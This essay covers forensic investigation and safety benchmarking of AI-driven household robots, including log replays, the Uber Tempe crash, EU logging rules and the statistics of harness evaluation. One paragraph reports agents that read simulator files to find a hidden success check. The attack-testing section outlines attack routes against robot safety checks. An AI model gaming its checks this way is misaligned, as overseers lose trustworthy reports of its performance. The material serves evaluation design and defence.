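The microphone recorded the glass breaking at 29.90 seconds, but the joint sensors show a jolt at 28.95 seconds, when the gripper touched the bottle. The investigator should work backward through the records from the jolt, because later events cannot have caused the contact.

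There are two plausible explanations. The depth camera may have measured the surface behind the clear glass, which would put the bottle 8 cm farther away in the robot's records than it really was. Alternatively, the recorded position was right and the filter sent safe commands, but a faulty joint controller did not follow them. The video would look much the same in both cases, but these fields would differ:

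| Field at the moment of contact | Wrong bottle position | Faulty joint controller |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the bottle used by the filter | 0.08 m | About zero |
| Command from the filter | Approach at up to 0.06 m/s | Back away |
| Measured joint motion | Matches the command | Still moving towards the bottle |
| Recorded bottle surface and measured gripper position | 8 cm apart | In the same place |

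The last row is the strongest evidence, because the gripper's position comes from the joint sensors and does not depend on the depth camera.

Suppose the fields match the first explanation. The arm followed its command, and the filter calculated the right speed for a bottle 0.08 m away. The admission check's arithmetic was also correct, but the real clearance was 0.01 m. The planning model's request was reasonable because its information showed a clear path. The first wrong entry is the bottle's position, recorded at 21.30 seconds when the harness located the bottle after moving it. Four later components relied on that entry.

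An engineer who ended the investigation at the filter might have lowered its α to make the arm slow down earlier. The gripper would still have hit the bottle, but more gently.

### Changing one thing and running it again

The investigator first replays the run unchanged to confirm that it reproduces the recorded decisions. The investigator then replays it again, changing only the bottle's position, which is corrected by 8 cm. The admission check is conventional software, so it gives the same result for the same inputs. With the corrected position, it finds a clearance of 0.01 m, below the limit of 0.05 m, and refuses the grasp.

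To test the rival explanation, that the controller was faulty, the investigator keeps the false position and simulates an arm that follows every command exactly. If the gripper still touches the bottle, the accident could have happened without a faulty controller.

A planning model or VLA may act differently on each replay, so one successful replay proves little. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this in tests of software agents that handle refunds and stock for a simulated shop. They restore the state before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then repeat the process with the original action and subtract its success rate from the replacement's, to remove the successes that the agent would have had on a second attempt anyway.

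They used this score to test how well 13 models could diagnose 62 failed runs. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but no model succeeded on five of the failures. When the researchers forced a strong model to change the last step of each run, its score fell by 17.1 points, which supports looking further back than the final error. Models that were good at explaining failures were not necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but the weakest of five models at supervising runs as they happened.

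Sometimes a robot fails even though no other action would have helped. *WhatIf* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, estimates the physical conditions of a failed run, such as mass and friction, and searches for an action that would have done better under them. If it finds none, the choice of action was not at fault.

### Why replays differ from the original

Even software replays can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated software environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state with the original run's random seed and followed a fixed script, without an AI model. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

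The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, every difference disappeared. Comparing replays with each other would not have revealed the fault, because five restored copies of the same state always agreed. An investigator who compared only success and failure would also have missed it, since the final outcomes never differed. A replay therefore has to match the original run step by step before anyone relies on it.

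The version of a hosted model that ran may also no longer be available, and the physics is even harder to reproduce. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which generates training data on recovering from failures, can return a simulator to the exact state before a decision and try other actions. Nobody can return a real bottle to its exact earlier state, and whether it tips depends on how full it was and exactly where the gripper touched it. The replay is therefore strong evidence that the admission check would have rejected the grasp, but it would be much weaker evidence that a slower gripper would have left the bottle standing.

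### How well software and people find the cause

Research on using robots' records to explain their failures largely starts with REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song presented in 2023. It condenses images, sound and robot states into a written summary, which a language model uses to explain the failure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that corrections planned with the explanation succeeded for 79.1% of simulated execution failures, compared with 41.9% without it.

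*DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures at the handoffs between a robot's modules. In the test, the robot must find a person, greet them, work out which object they mean and present it. The software compares the state each module reported with a state it reconstructs independently from the trace. It must cite the time interval that supports its conclusion and gives no label when the evidence is insufficient.

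Ten of the 20 simulated runs failed. In six of those, the modules on both sides of the failed handoff had reported success, so a search for error messages would have found nothing. For example, the navigation module finished when the robot reached the right place, but the greeting module also required the robot to face the person. The software found a cause for nine of the ten failures.

It then analysed eight runs on a real robot. Its labels for the outcome matched human judgements in all eight. Three of the runs failed wholly or partly, and in two of those its label for the failed handoff also matched. Eight runs are far too few to give an accuracy rate, but they show that the method can work without a simulator's perfect knowledge of the scene.

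General-purpose models do much worse when they work from video alone. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, four open models were right 47% to 60% of the time about whether a failure had occurred. They correctly identified when it occurred in only 6% to 14% of cases. An investigator should therefore use sensors to establish when harm occurred and use a model mainly to suggest explanations.

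People are more reliable but still disagree. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers labelled 30 failed runs without knowing how the robot had been configured, and their majority verdict matched the original label in 27. Some questions cannot be answered from the data. *RoboQuest* (2026) used simulator states logged 20 times a second and the images the model received, but could not determine whether some damage came from clumsy movement or from a consequence the model had failed to foresee.

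### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's logs were detailed enough for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to reconstruct its decisions, and the board published its report in 2019.

| Time before impact | What the log showed |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected an object, which the system classified as a vehicle |
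| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classified the object as a bicycle |
| 1.2 s | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, and a one-second delay on emergency action began |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, the car began to slow and an alert sounded |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

The log showed that the sensors had detected the pedestrian. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

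Volvo and Uber then each replayed the crash with one part changed. Volvo simulated it with its own braking system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber ran revised software on the recorded sensor data and reported that the software would have started braking about four seconds before the impact.

Investigators needed more than the driving system's log to determine who was responsible. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It based this finding on footage from a camera inside the car and on phone records. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. An investigator who used only the log could have described the driving system's errors in detail but missed the operator's failure to catch them.

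### Whose account the record contains

A planning model's written reasoning may not be what caused its action, as the SafeHarness tests showed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved a wrong claim, unchanged, from the models' own earlier thoughts to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An explanation that discussed only the claim's content would leave out the effect of its source.

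An investigator can experimentally test the planning model's stated reason for a decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a method for improving the harnesses of software agents, keeps a run fixed up to one decision and edits only what the model sees at that point. If a robot's planning model wrote that it chose a cup because it was the nearest, the investigator can change the recorded distances and sample the decision again. If the model keeps choosing the same cup, distance was probably not the reason.

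The company that holds the log may also be under investigation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. Cruise had video of this but left the dragging out of a report to the federal safety regulator. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, because the recording was intact.

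In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that accountability depends on finding this out. Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots in 2022.

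Aviation also has independent investigators with the authority to obtain the recorder and the expertise to read it. Household robot accidents that injure someone should be investigated this way too, although minor ones, such as a broken bottle, never will be. A recorder cannot store why a large neural network chose an action in a form that people can read, but it can preserve the exact inputs, outputs and versions that an investigator needs for a replay test.

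### What the law requires

Recording duties in Europe depend on the type of product. Under the EU AI Act's basic rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has separate rules for machines, including robots, and cars have their own recorders.

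| Rule | What it covers | How long to keep it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, products in Annex I | The same | At least six months | From 2 August 2028, but not directly to machinery |
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions in the machine and new versions of its safety software | Five years after the upload | From 20 January 2027 |
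| Machinery Regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour | Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | One year after collection | From 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | Activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | Until newer entries replace the old ones | Since January 2021 |
| EU event data recorders | Speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash | Saved after a crash | All new cars since July 2024 |

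The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's original dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the new dates and states that they are fixed, so a delay in technical standards will not change them.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a different section of Annex I. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations. The maker of an ordinary household robot would therefore find its recording duties in the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's duties could still apply to a robot used for a purpose listed in Annex III, or to one that is legally a medical device or a toy.

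For products that the AI Act does cover, the Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety function. An AI system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not if it only provides assistance, convenience or automation. A model that detects people so that a robot can stop would probably qualify, but a planning model that only chooses which cup to fetch probably would not. If only safety functions had been recorded in the bottle case, the records might have left out the planner's request.

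The Machinery Regulation also leaves some questions open, such as whether a robot has "self-evolving behaviour" if its neural network no longer changes after sale. The draft European standard in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) covers how to design tracing logs and collect evidence, which should make at least the duties on software changes more concrete.

None of these rules gives an injured person unrestricted access to the log. The records required by the Machinery Regulation exist only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will help in court by letting a judge order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

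The law may require much less of a vehicle recorder than an investigation needs. UN Regulation 157 requires timestamps accurate to about one second. That is usually enough to establish whether the system or the driver was in control, but not to reconstruct the last 1.2 seconds of the Tempe crash.

### Auditing runs in which nothing broke

Routine audits use the same records to find problems before an accident. The simplest method is to check every stored run against formal safety rules, some of which concern the order of events. For example, each motion must follow an "allowed" verdict with the same attempt number, and no motion may follow a protective stop until a person has reset the robot.

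Other rules concern measured values, and a program can calculate how close each run came to breaking them. For the rule that the gripper must stay at least 0.05 m from the bottle, the safety margin of a run is:

```
margin = smallest recorded distance − 0.05 m
```

If the rule sets a minimum distance of 0.05 m, a run with a smallest distance of 0.11 m has a margin of 0.06 m. A run with a smallest distance of 0.06 m has a margin of 0.01 m, which an auditor could count as a near miss, and at 0.03 m the robot has broken the rule. Auditors should count near misses per thousand grasps, or per unit of some other measure of use, because a busier robot will have more of them. A rising rate can reveal a loosening camera mount or a worn gripper before anything breaks.

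The run in which the bottle broke would pass this audit because the smallest distance recorded before the contact was 0.08 m, a margin of 0.03 m. Formal rules can only test the recorded values, so an audit also needs independent signals, such as unexpected jolts in the joints.

A vision-language model can screen stored video for failures that the harness missed. *Guardian* (2025), a model trained for this, detected 76% of failed executions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, a model with those rates would flag 38 failures and about 86 successes, so reviewers would watch about 124 videos instead of 1,000. They would miss the other 12 failures unless they also sampled unflagged runs. Guardian was weakest when the robot had handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state, detecting only 61% of those failures.

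Refusals need a separate random sample because they don't cause accidents that would prompt an investigation. If reviewers examine 100 refusals and judge 12 to be false vetoes, the true share is probably between 6% and 20%. They should sample from each type of refusal, or the most common type will make up most of the sample. People usually override refusals rarely enough that reviewers can examine every case. If people keep overriding the same check without harm, its limit may be too strict, or they may have become careless.

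Auditors then have to recognise when separate incidents share a cause. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to explain each failure and then groups similar explanations. In its robot-manipulation study, the explanations scored 0.76 for agreement with experts' explanations, although another language model did the scoring. Such a system could show that the broken bottle was one of several incidents involving clear glass.

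### Revising the harness from its own traces

Most investigations are meant to lead to a change, and when a coding agent makes that change, its success can depend on the evidence it gets. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a test called Fly-by-Code on six simulated tasks for flying robots. Agents succeeded in 31.7% of trials when they received only the final result, 48.3% when they also received execution traces, and 75% when they could look for evidence themselves. Recording a fixed set of fields helps, but those fields may not include the evidence needed to investigate a particular failure.

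*RegenHarness* places several gates between a recorded failure and a new version of the harness:

1. Each proposed change comes with a manifest. It identifies the part to be changed, the traces that prompted the change, the intended effect and the version to restore if the change fails.
2. The new version runs through a fixed set of regression tests. These include ordinary tasks as well as outdated evidence, repeated requests, interrupted runs and conflicts over hardware.
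3. The harness accepts the change only if the safety and evidence rules remain intact, no designated test gets worse and a measure chosen in advance improves. The release also needs authorisation.
4. The new version takes effect between missions, so no robot changes its rules halfway through a task.
5. If the release fails, the harness returns to the last accepted version.

The program that proposes changes cannot weaken these acceptance rules, the check that commits task progress or the safety interlocks below the harness. It can revise what information the models receive, the task templates, the choice between skills and the recovery steps. After the bottle accident, it could propose a template that makes the robot look again with its wrist camera after moving anything made of glass. An engineer would have to widen the margin in the safety filter, because the program cannot revise it.

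Nobody yet knows how well these gates work. The developers describe a comparison between a frozen harness and a revised one, using tasks kept separate from those that prompted the revision, but they report no results. The gates also depend on which tests are included. If no regression test includes clear glass, a later change could remove the extra look and still pass, so a test should be added for every accident investigated.

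D-World's gate for revising its digital twin is weaker in this respect. Wen and Wang's system can reject a revision only because of how it performs on the latest stretch of motion. The planner receives the effects on earlier stretches, but they cannot block the change, so a correction that accounts for the latest error could bring back an earlier one.

Frequent revisions can also have legal consequences. High-risk systems already on the market before the AI Act's new dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A builder who revises the harness of such a system every week should keep the manifests, because they show how much each revision changed.

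Traces can also be used to retrain the models, but they need to be checked first. Liang and colleagues propose using an evaluation to decide which traces are reliable enough for training. Without that step, a VLA could be trained on the trace of the bottle run, which wrongly records that the robot stayed 8 cm away from the glass it broke.

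## Measuring whether a harness makes a robot safer

A revised harness can pass every regression test and still leave the robot no safer, or make it safer only by stopping it from working. To tell whether a revision helps, a team has to compare versions of the harness under identical conditions and measure more than how many tasks the robot completes. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* treats an agent's performance as a property of the model and its harness together, so a result applies only to the pair that the team tested, and the team has to test again when it changes the model.

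### A test plan

For the cup robot, the comparison could run as follows:

1. Fix everything outside the harness, including the exact model version, its reasoning budget, the tools, the robot and the time limit.
2. Run the robot with its tools but without checks. This baseline belongs in a simulator, or on a real arm with a plastic bottle and nobody within reach.
3. Add one component at a time, for example the path check, then the safety filter, then the outcome evaluator.
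4. Remove each component in turn from the complete harness.
5. Use the same scenes and random seeds for every version.

Step 4 matters because a component's gain depends on which other components are running. For instance, SafeHarness's two checks together gained about seven percentage points less than the sum of their separate gains.

| Measure | How to count it for the cup robot |
|---|---|
| Task success | Runs that end with the cup in the person's hand within the time limit |
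| Collision avoidance | Runs in which the robot hits nothing |
| Safe success | Runs that meet both conditions |
| False vetoes | Share of safe calls that the harness refuses |
| Added delay | Time from camera image to resulting motion, with and without the component |
| Human interventions | Times per run that a person answers, corrects, resets or stops the robot |

Evaluations should take collision data from the simulator's contact record or from force sensors. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which a language model acting as safety judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe trajectories, either calling them safe or picking out the wrong step. For real robots, the paper recommends a fixed time budget, an operator at the emergency stop throughout, and a person who judges success from the physical result.

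False vetoes are the hardest errors to count, because a refused call has no outcome. A simulator can save the state at each refusal, carry out the refused call in a copy and record whether anything goes wrong. On a real arm with harmless props, the team can run a check in shadow mode, where the check records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Tabbara and colleagues report how often their filters intervened, alongside success and collision rates, but the intervention rate can't replace a count of false vetoes, because an intervention may be justified or mistaken.

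In their tests, filters that received the exact state from the simulator completed more tasks than filters that worked from images, with similar or fewer collisions. A team that sees a similar improvement when it gives its own harness the exact state should work on perception before adjusting the filter.

Timing only the check would understate the delay. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness whose geometric filter takes 21 ms per call, while the perception that locates obstacles takes 171 ms. A gripper moving at 0.50 m/s covers 8.5 cm during those 171 ms.

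### Why no single score is enough

Task success rates can hide frequent collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined six agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of their successful runs included a collision, because the usual scoring lets a robot slide along whatever it hits. When the simulator instead blocked the robot at each collision, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points.

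The same work tested a guard that blocks risky forward moves. Under the usual scoring, the guard left task success unchanged but raised the share of successes without a collision by 4 to 12 percentage points. Measuring only task success would have missed this improvement.

Collision avoidance has the opposite fault, since a robot that never moves scores 100%. CarryOn's results come close to showing this problem. Wang and colleagues tested a VLA already trained on collision-free demonstrations, in 900 simulated episodes from two suites of the LIBERO-Safety benchmark. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

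| Version | Finished without a violation | Broke a safety constraint | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 25.3% | 52.6% | 22.1% |
| With a filter adapted from AEGIS | 25.4% | 37.7% | 36.9% |
| With CarryOn's filter | 25.6% | 6.1% | 68.3% |
| A robot that never moves | 0% | 0% | 100% |

CarryOn's filter cut the violation rate from 52.6% to 6.1%, but nearly all of the episodes in which it prevented a violation ended with the task unfinished. Near a glass bottle or a child, an unfinished task is better than a violation. However, the robot still fetches the cup safely only a quarter of the time, which the drop in violations alone does not show.

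A robot can also appear safe because it fails at its task before reaching a hazard. In the SafeHarness tests, GPT-6 Astra without added skills or checks avoided the obstacle in 50.6% of episodes when the obstacle was beside the target and in 74.4% when it was farther along the route. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher figure to episodes that failed before the arm got that far.

### Rare hazards and false vetoes

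Most calls in a home are harmless, so even a check with a low false-veto rate will wrongly block many of them. Suppose the planning model makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them hazardous. A check that catches 95% of the hazardous calls and wrongly vetoes 2% of the safe ones would block about 200 safe calls along with 9 or 10 hazardous ones.

| | Hazardous calls | Safe calls |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9.5 | 199.8 |
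| Allowed | 0.5 | 9,790.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

The check stops 9 or 10 hazards and about 200 safe calls, so only one refusal in 22 is correct.

Operators who see mostly mistaken refusals tend to respond more slowly, approve overrides without looking, loosen the limits or switch the check off. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and it also occurs with patient monitors in hospitals. Uber added its one-second delay on emergency braking because of false alarms too. If an operator overrode 90% of refusals out of habit, the check would prevent about one of the ten hazards.

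The false-veto rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the refusals to be correct. A second look can help, and the robot needs it only after a refusal. If a view from another camera cleared 90% of the false vetoes and confirmed 95% of the real hazards, about 20 false vetoes and nine correct refusals would remain, so nearly one refusal in three would be correct.

False alarms during a motion also waste time. Grid Robotics cites an estimate for a detector that stops a failing run and resets the scene. By that estimate, even an idealised detector loses more time to unnecessary resets than it saves once its false-alarm rate exceeds 2.0% to 3.3%.

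This problem tends not to show up in safety benchmarks because nearly every scene in them contains a hazard. A team should measure the catch rate on hazardous scenes and the false-veto rate on ordinary ones, then weight the two by how often hazards appear in its own traces.

### How many trials are enough

The SafeHarness arm avoided collisions in 33 of 40 real trials with its harness (82.5%, 95% confidence interval about 68% to 91%) and in 18 of 40 without it (45%, interval about 31% to 60%). The intervals do not overlap, so the harness very probably helped, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than the measured 37.5 percentage points.

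A perfect score also leaves room for failure. CarryOn's filter was on for 20 real trials with an obstacle, and the arm completed all of them without contact. If the true failure rate were 14%, a run of 20 clean trials would still happen about 5% of the time. After `n` trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

```
highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
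```

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the accident rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an accident. At five minutes each, including the time to reset the table, that is 250 hours. If one accident occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a robot doing 20 tasks a day would have an accident every 50 days on average.

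The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand grasps of one cup in one place would provide little evidence about other cups. Benchmarks that repeat scenes have the same problem. SafeLIBERO's full set has 1,600 episodes but only 32 scenarios, with 50 variations of each. With an assumed, modest correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same scenario, the 1,600 episodes provide about as much information as 271 independent ones. The margin of error on a 69% avoidance rate would then grow from 2.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

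Comparing two harnesses takes more trials than most papers run. Park and colleagues measured a gain of 2.5 percentage points in safe success over AEGIS, with 320 episodes for each system. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +10 points. A team would need about 6,300 episodes per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points.

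Matched scenes can reduce this number, which is why the plan includes step 5. Suppose one version succeeds in 60 of 100 scenes and another in 69. If the two sets of scenes were unrelated, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If both versions ran in the same scenes, the analyst can set aside every scene where both had the same outcome. If the new version won 12 of the remaining 15 scenes and lost three, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

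### Why layers do not multiply

As with outcome evaluators, a second safety check helps most when its errors have different causes from the first's. If a path check and a safety filter each miss 5% of hazards independently, only 0.25% of hazards get past both. But if no camera detects a glass bottle, both checks will miss it.

Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor, `β`, the share of each check's misses that come from a cause common to both. If each check misses a share `q` of hazards, the chance that both miss is roughly:

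```
both miss ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²
```

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both checks miss (q = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 5% |

If a common cause accounts for only a tenth of the misses, both checks miss together almost three times as often as multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Adding a third check that used the same cameras would barely improve the result in the last row.

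Such causes are realistic, since Hu and colleagues attribute most of AEGIS's remaining collisions to perception. Any second filter that used the same point cloud to locate obstacles would have the same errors. A force limit in the arm doesn't rely on the point cloud, but it acts only after contact.

False vetoes accumulate as checks are added. If two checks each refuse 2% of safe calls and their errors are independent, together they refuse almost 4%. An added layer can therefore raise the overall false veto rate by nearly its own rate while removing few hazards.

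To estimate `β`, a team can expose both checks to the same set of hazards and count how many both miss. With 1,000 hazards, independent checks would both miss two or three, and a beta factor of 10% would raise that to about seven. The set needs to include glass, glare, clutter and poor light, because these conditions are likely to make several checks fail at once.

### What the main benchmarks score

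SafeLIBERO and LIBERO-Safety test simulated robot arms. Grid Robotics describes RoboHarm, which tests whether models refuse harmful instructions in text and on a real robot.

| | SafeLIBERO | LIBERO-Safety | RoboHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 32 scenarios with one added obstacle each | 75 tasks in five suites, with clutter, moving obstacles, human hands and unsafe instructions | Harmful instructions |
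| Scoring | The obstacle must not move more than 1 mm; a collision does not end the run | Any violation ends the run as a failure; unsafe instructions require a refusal | Share of instructions refused |
| Omissions | People, moving hazards and damage to other objects | Real contact, hardware delay and unpredictable people | A refusal rate does not measure safe completion of ordinary tasks |
| Leading or typical result | 78.1% safe success (SafeHarness with GPT-6 Astra) | 64% average success in the four physical suites (π0.5) | 72% refused in text, 18% on the robot (six models together) |

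SafeLIBERO's safety rule applies only to the added obstacle, so a robot can knock over everything else on the table without losing points. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap by monitoring every eligible object that was not part of the task. Its filter, which protects the whole arm and any object it holds, kept 97.4% of episodes free of violations, but the robot completed the task safely in only 59.4%. That figure is not directly comparable with SafeHarness's 78.1%, because the scoring differed and SafeHarness had a planning model that could choose another route.

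Researchers often change how a benchmark is scored. Wilkinson and colleagues changed both how SafeLIBERO detects collisions and what counts as success. Published avoidance rates for AEGIS on this benchmark range from 64.7% to 77.9%, and the highest came from a test in which the gripper could not rotate. A team testing a new harness should therefore rerun the baseline itself under the same rules.

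The discrepancy is much larger on LIBERO-Safety. In the easiest tabletop-obstacle tasks, Cui and colleagues report 58.0% success and 2.7% collisions for π0.5 after training on their safe demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tested the released version of that model on the same set of tasks and measured 17.3% violation-free success and 69.3% violations. Part of the gap may arise because Cui and colleagues count collisions that end an episode, while Wang and colleagues count any breach of a constraint. A reader still cannot tell from the headline figures how often this VLA hits things.

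Cui and colleagues also ran a conventional motion planner that received the exact positions of all objects. On the hardest tasks with human hands, it succeeded in 87.0% of runs without a collision, compared with 51.3% success and 10.0% collisions for the VLA π0.5. Most of π0.5's failures on these tasks were runs that stalled, wandered or timed out. The planner's score suggests that models have plenty of room to improve on these tasks.

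LIBERO-Safety tests how models respond to unsafe instructions by showing them one picture and one request, without moving a robot. The two models tested refused 80% and 56% of openly malicious requests but only 20% and 36% of the subtlest. RoboHarm's fall from 72% to 18% indicates that even a model that answered well in such a test would not reliably act as safely when controlling a moving arm.

Other benchmarks cover more of the household problem. According to Grid Robotics, SafeAgentBench scores whether a model refuses hazardous tasks during planning, and IS-Bench checks whether an agent takes precautions at the right point in a household task. For the cup robot, that could mean moving the bottle before reaching for the cup. A model could score perfectly on refusals by refusing everything, so Grid Robotics recommends reporting refusals, excessive refusals, safe completions and serious violations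 separately.

### Simulators that pause while the model thinks

If a simulator pauses during each decision, the delay from a slow check doesn't affect the measured safety. A harness that takes ten extra seconds to check every move then looks safer than a fast one, even though people and objects would have moved in that time.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, tested eight vision-language models on 36 crowded city routes. Each model travelled every route twice, once with the simulation paused while the model made decisions and once with it left running.

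| Average result | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Collisions while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions while the robot was acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |

The change was not visible in task success. The models' ranking by collisions also changed. Inkling had the fewest collisions in the paused test, but Claude Fable had the fewest in the running test, and Grok went from relatively few to the most.

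When the models used more than their default reasoning effort, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run, while task success barely changed. Fable moved slightly farther per decision at higher effort than at medium effort (1.88 metres instead of 1.69), but its response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds.

The comparison has limits. Only the running test's prompts told the models that the world would keep moving and encouraged shorter moves. Most of the extra collisions happened while the robot waited for its model, and a fast local controller that moved the robot aside might prevent many of them. The route results are also weak evidence of how a robot arm would perform at a table. Grid Robotics cites a broader set of 54 tasks with moving elements, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with the simulator paused and 17 with it running.

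A paused test is still useful for finding out whether a model can choose a safe action at all. The team should report its results separately and repeat the comparison in real time before concluding that the harness makes the robot safer.

### Testing under deliberate attack

Accident tests cover a sample of hazards, but an attacker searches for the ones that a check misses. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 60. The results of an attack test should therefore include how many attempts were allowed and what the attackers knew. Attackers succeeded against RoboGuard about twice as often when they could see its internal state.

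The test should cover every route an attacker could use, including spoken requests, text visible to the cameras, network messages and altered sensor data. It should count unsafe motions as well as unsafe answers, and run in a simulator or on an isolated robot with harmless props. Some attacks should stay hidden from the developers until the final test, or the harness may end up blocking only familiar wording. The test should also include ordinary requests, because a rule that stops an attack may also block a harmless request for a kitchen knife.

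A model can also defeat a test when no attacker is involved. In one study that Grid Robotics cites, agents read simulator files that no physical robot could read and found a hidden success check within one session. In a separate test, the tools no longer showed whether the task had succeeded, so the agents had to decide when to finish. Under that change, two systems' average scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1. The model should therefore have no access to the program that scores a run.

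### Harness cards

Test results are hard to compare when papers omit these conditions. In one comparison on 456 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% in OpenAI's Codex harness and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Grid Robotics proposes that every published result come with a "harness card" of seven items. The right-hand column shows an illustrative card for the cup robot.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning budget |
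| Harness | Version, prompts, skill library, memory and verifiers |
| Body and interfaces | Wheeled base and one arm; the model calls fixed tools; controllers run at 1 kHz |
| Observations | Head and wrist cameras with measured depth; no positions from the simulator |
| Time | The world keeps moving while the model computes |
| Runs | 32 scenes with ten seeds each, and 95% intervals |
| Interventions | Definition and rate of human and rule-based interventions; how a person can cancel or take over |

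The card does not include the step limit, which can determine the result. Grid Robotics reports that one system's success rate on RoboDojo fell from 47.1% to 1.0% under the benchmark's own limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after that limit.

For a safety claim, the card should also give the false-veto rate, the number of hazards in the test and the sensors each check depends on. Without the list of sensors, a reader might multiply the miss rates of two checks that rely on the same camera.
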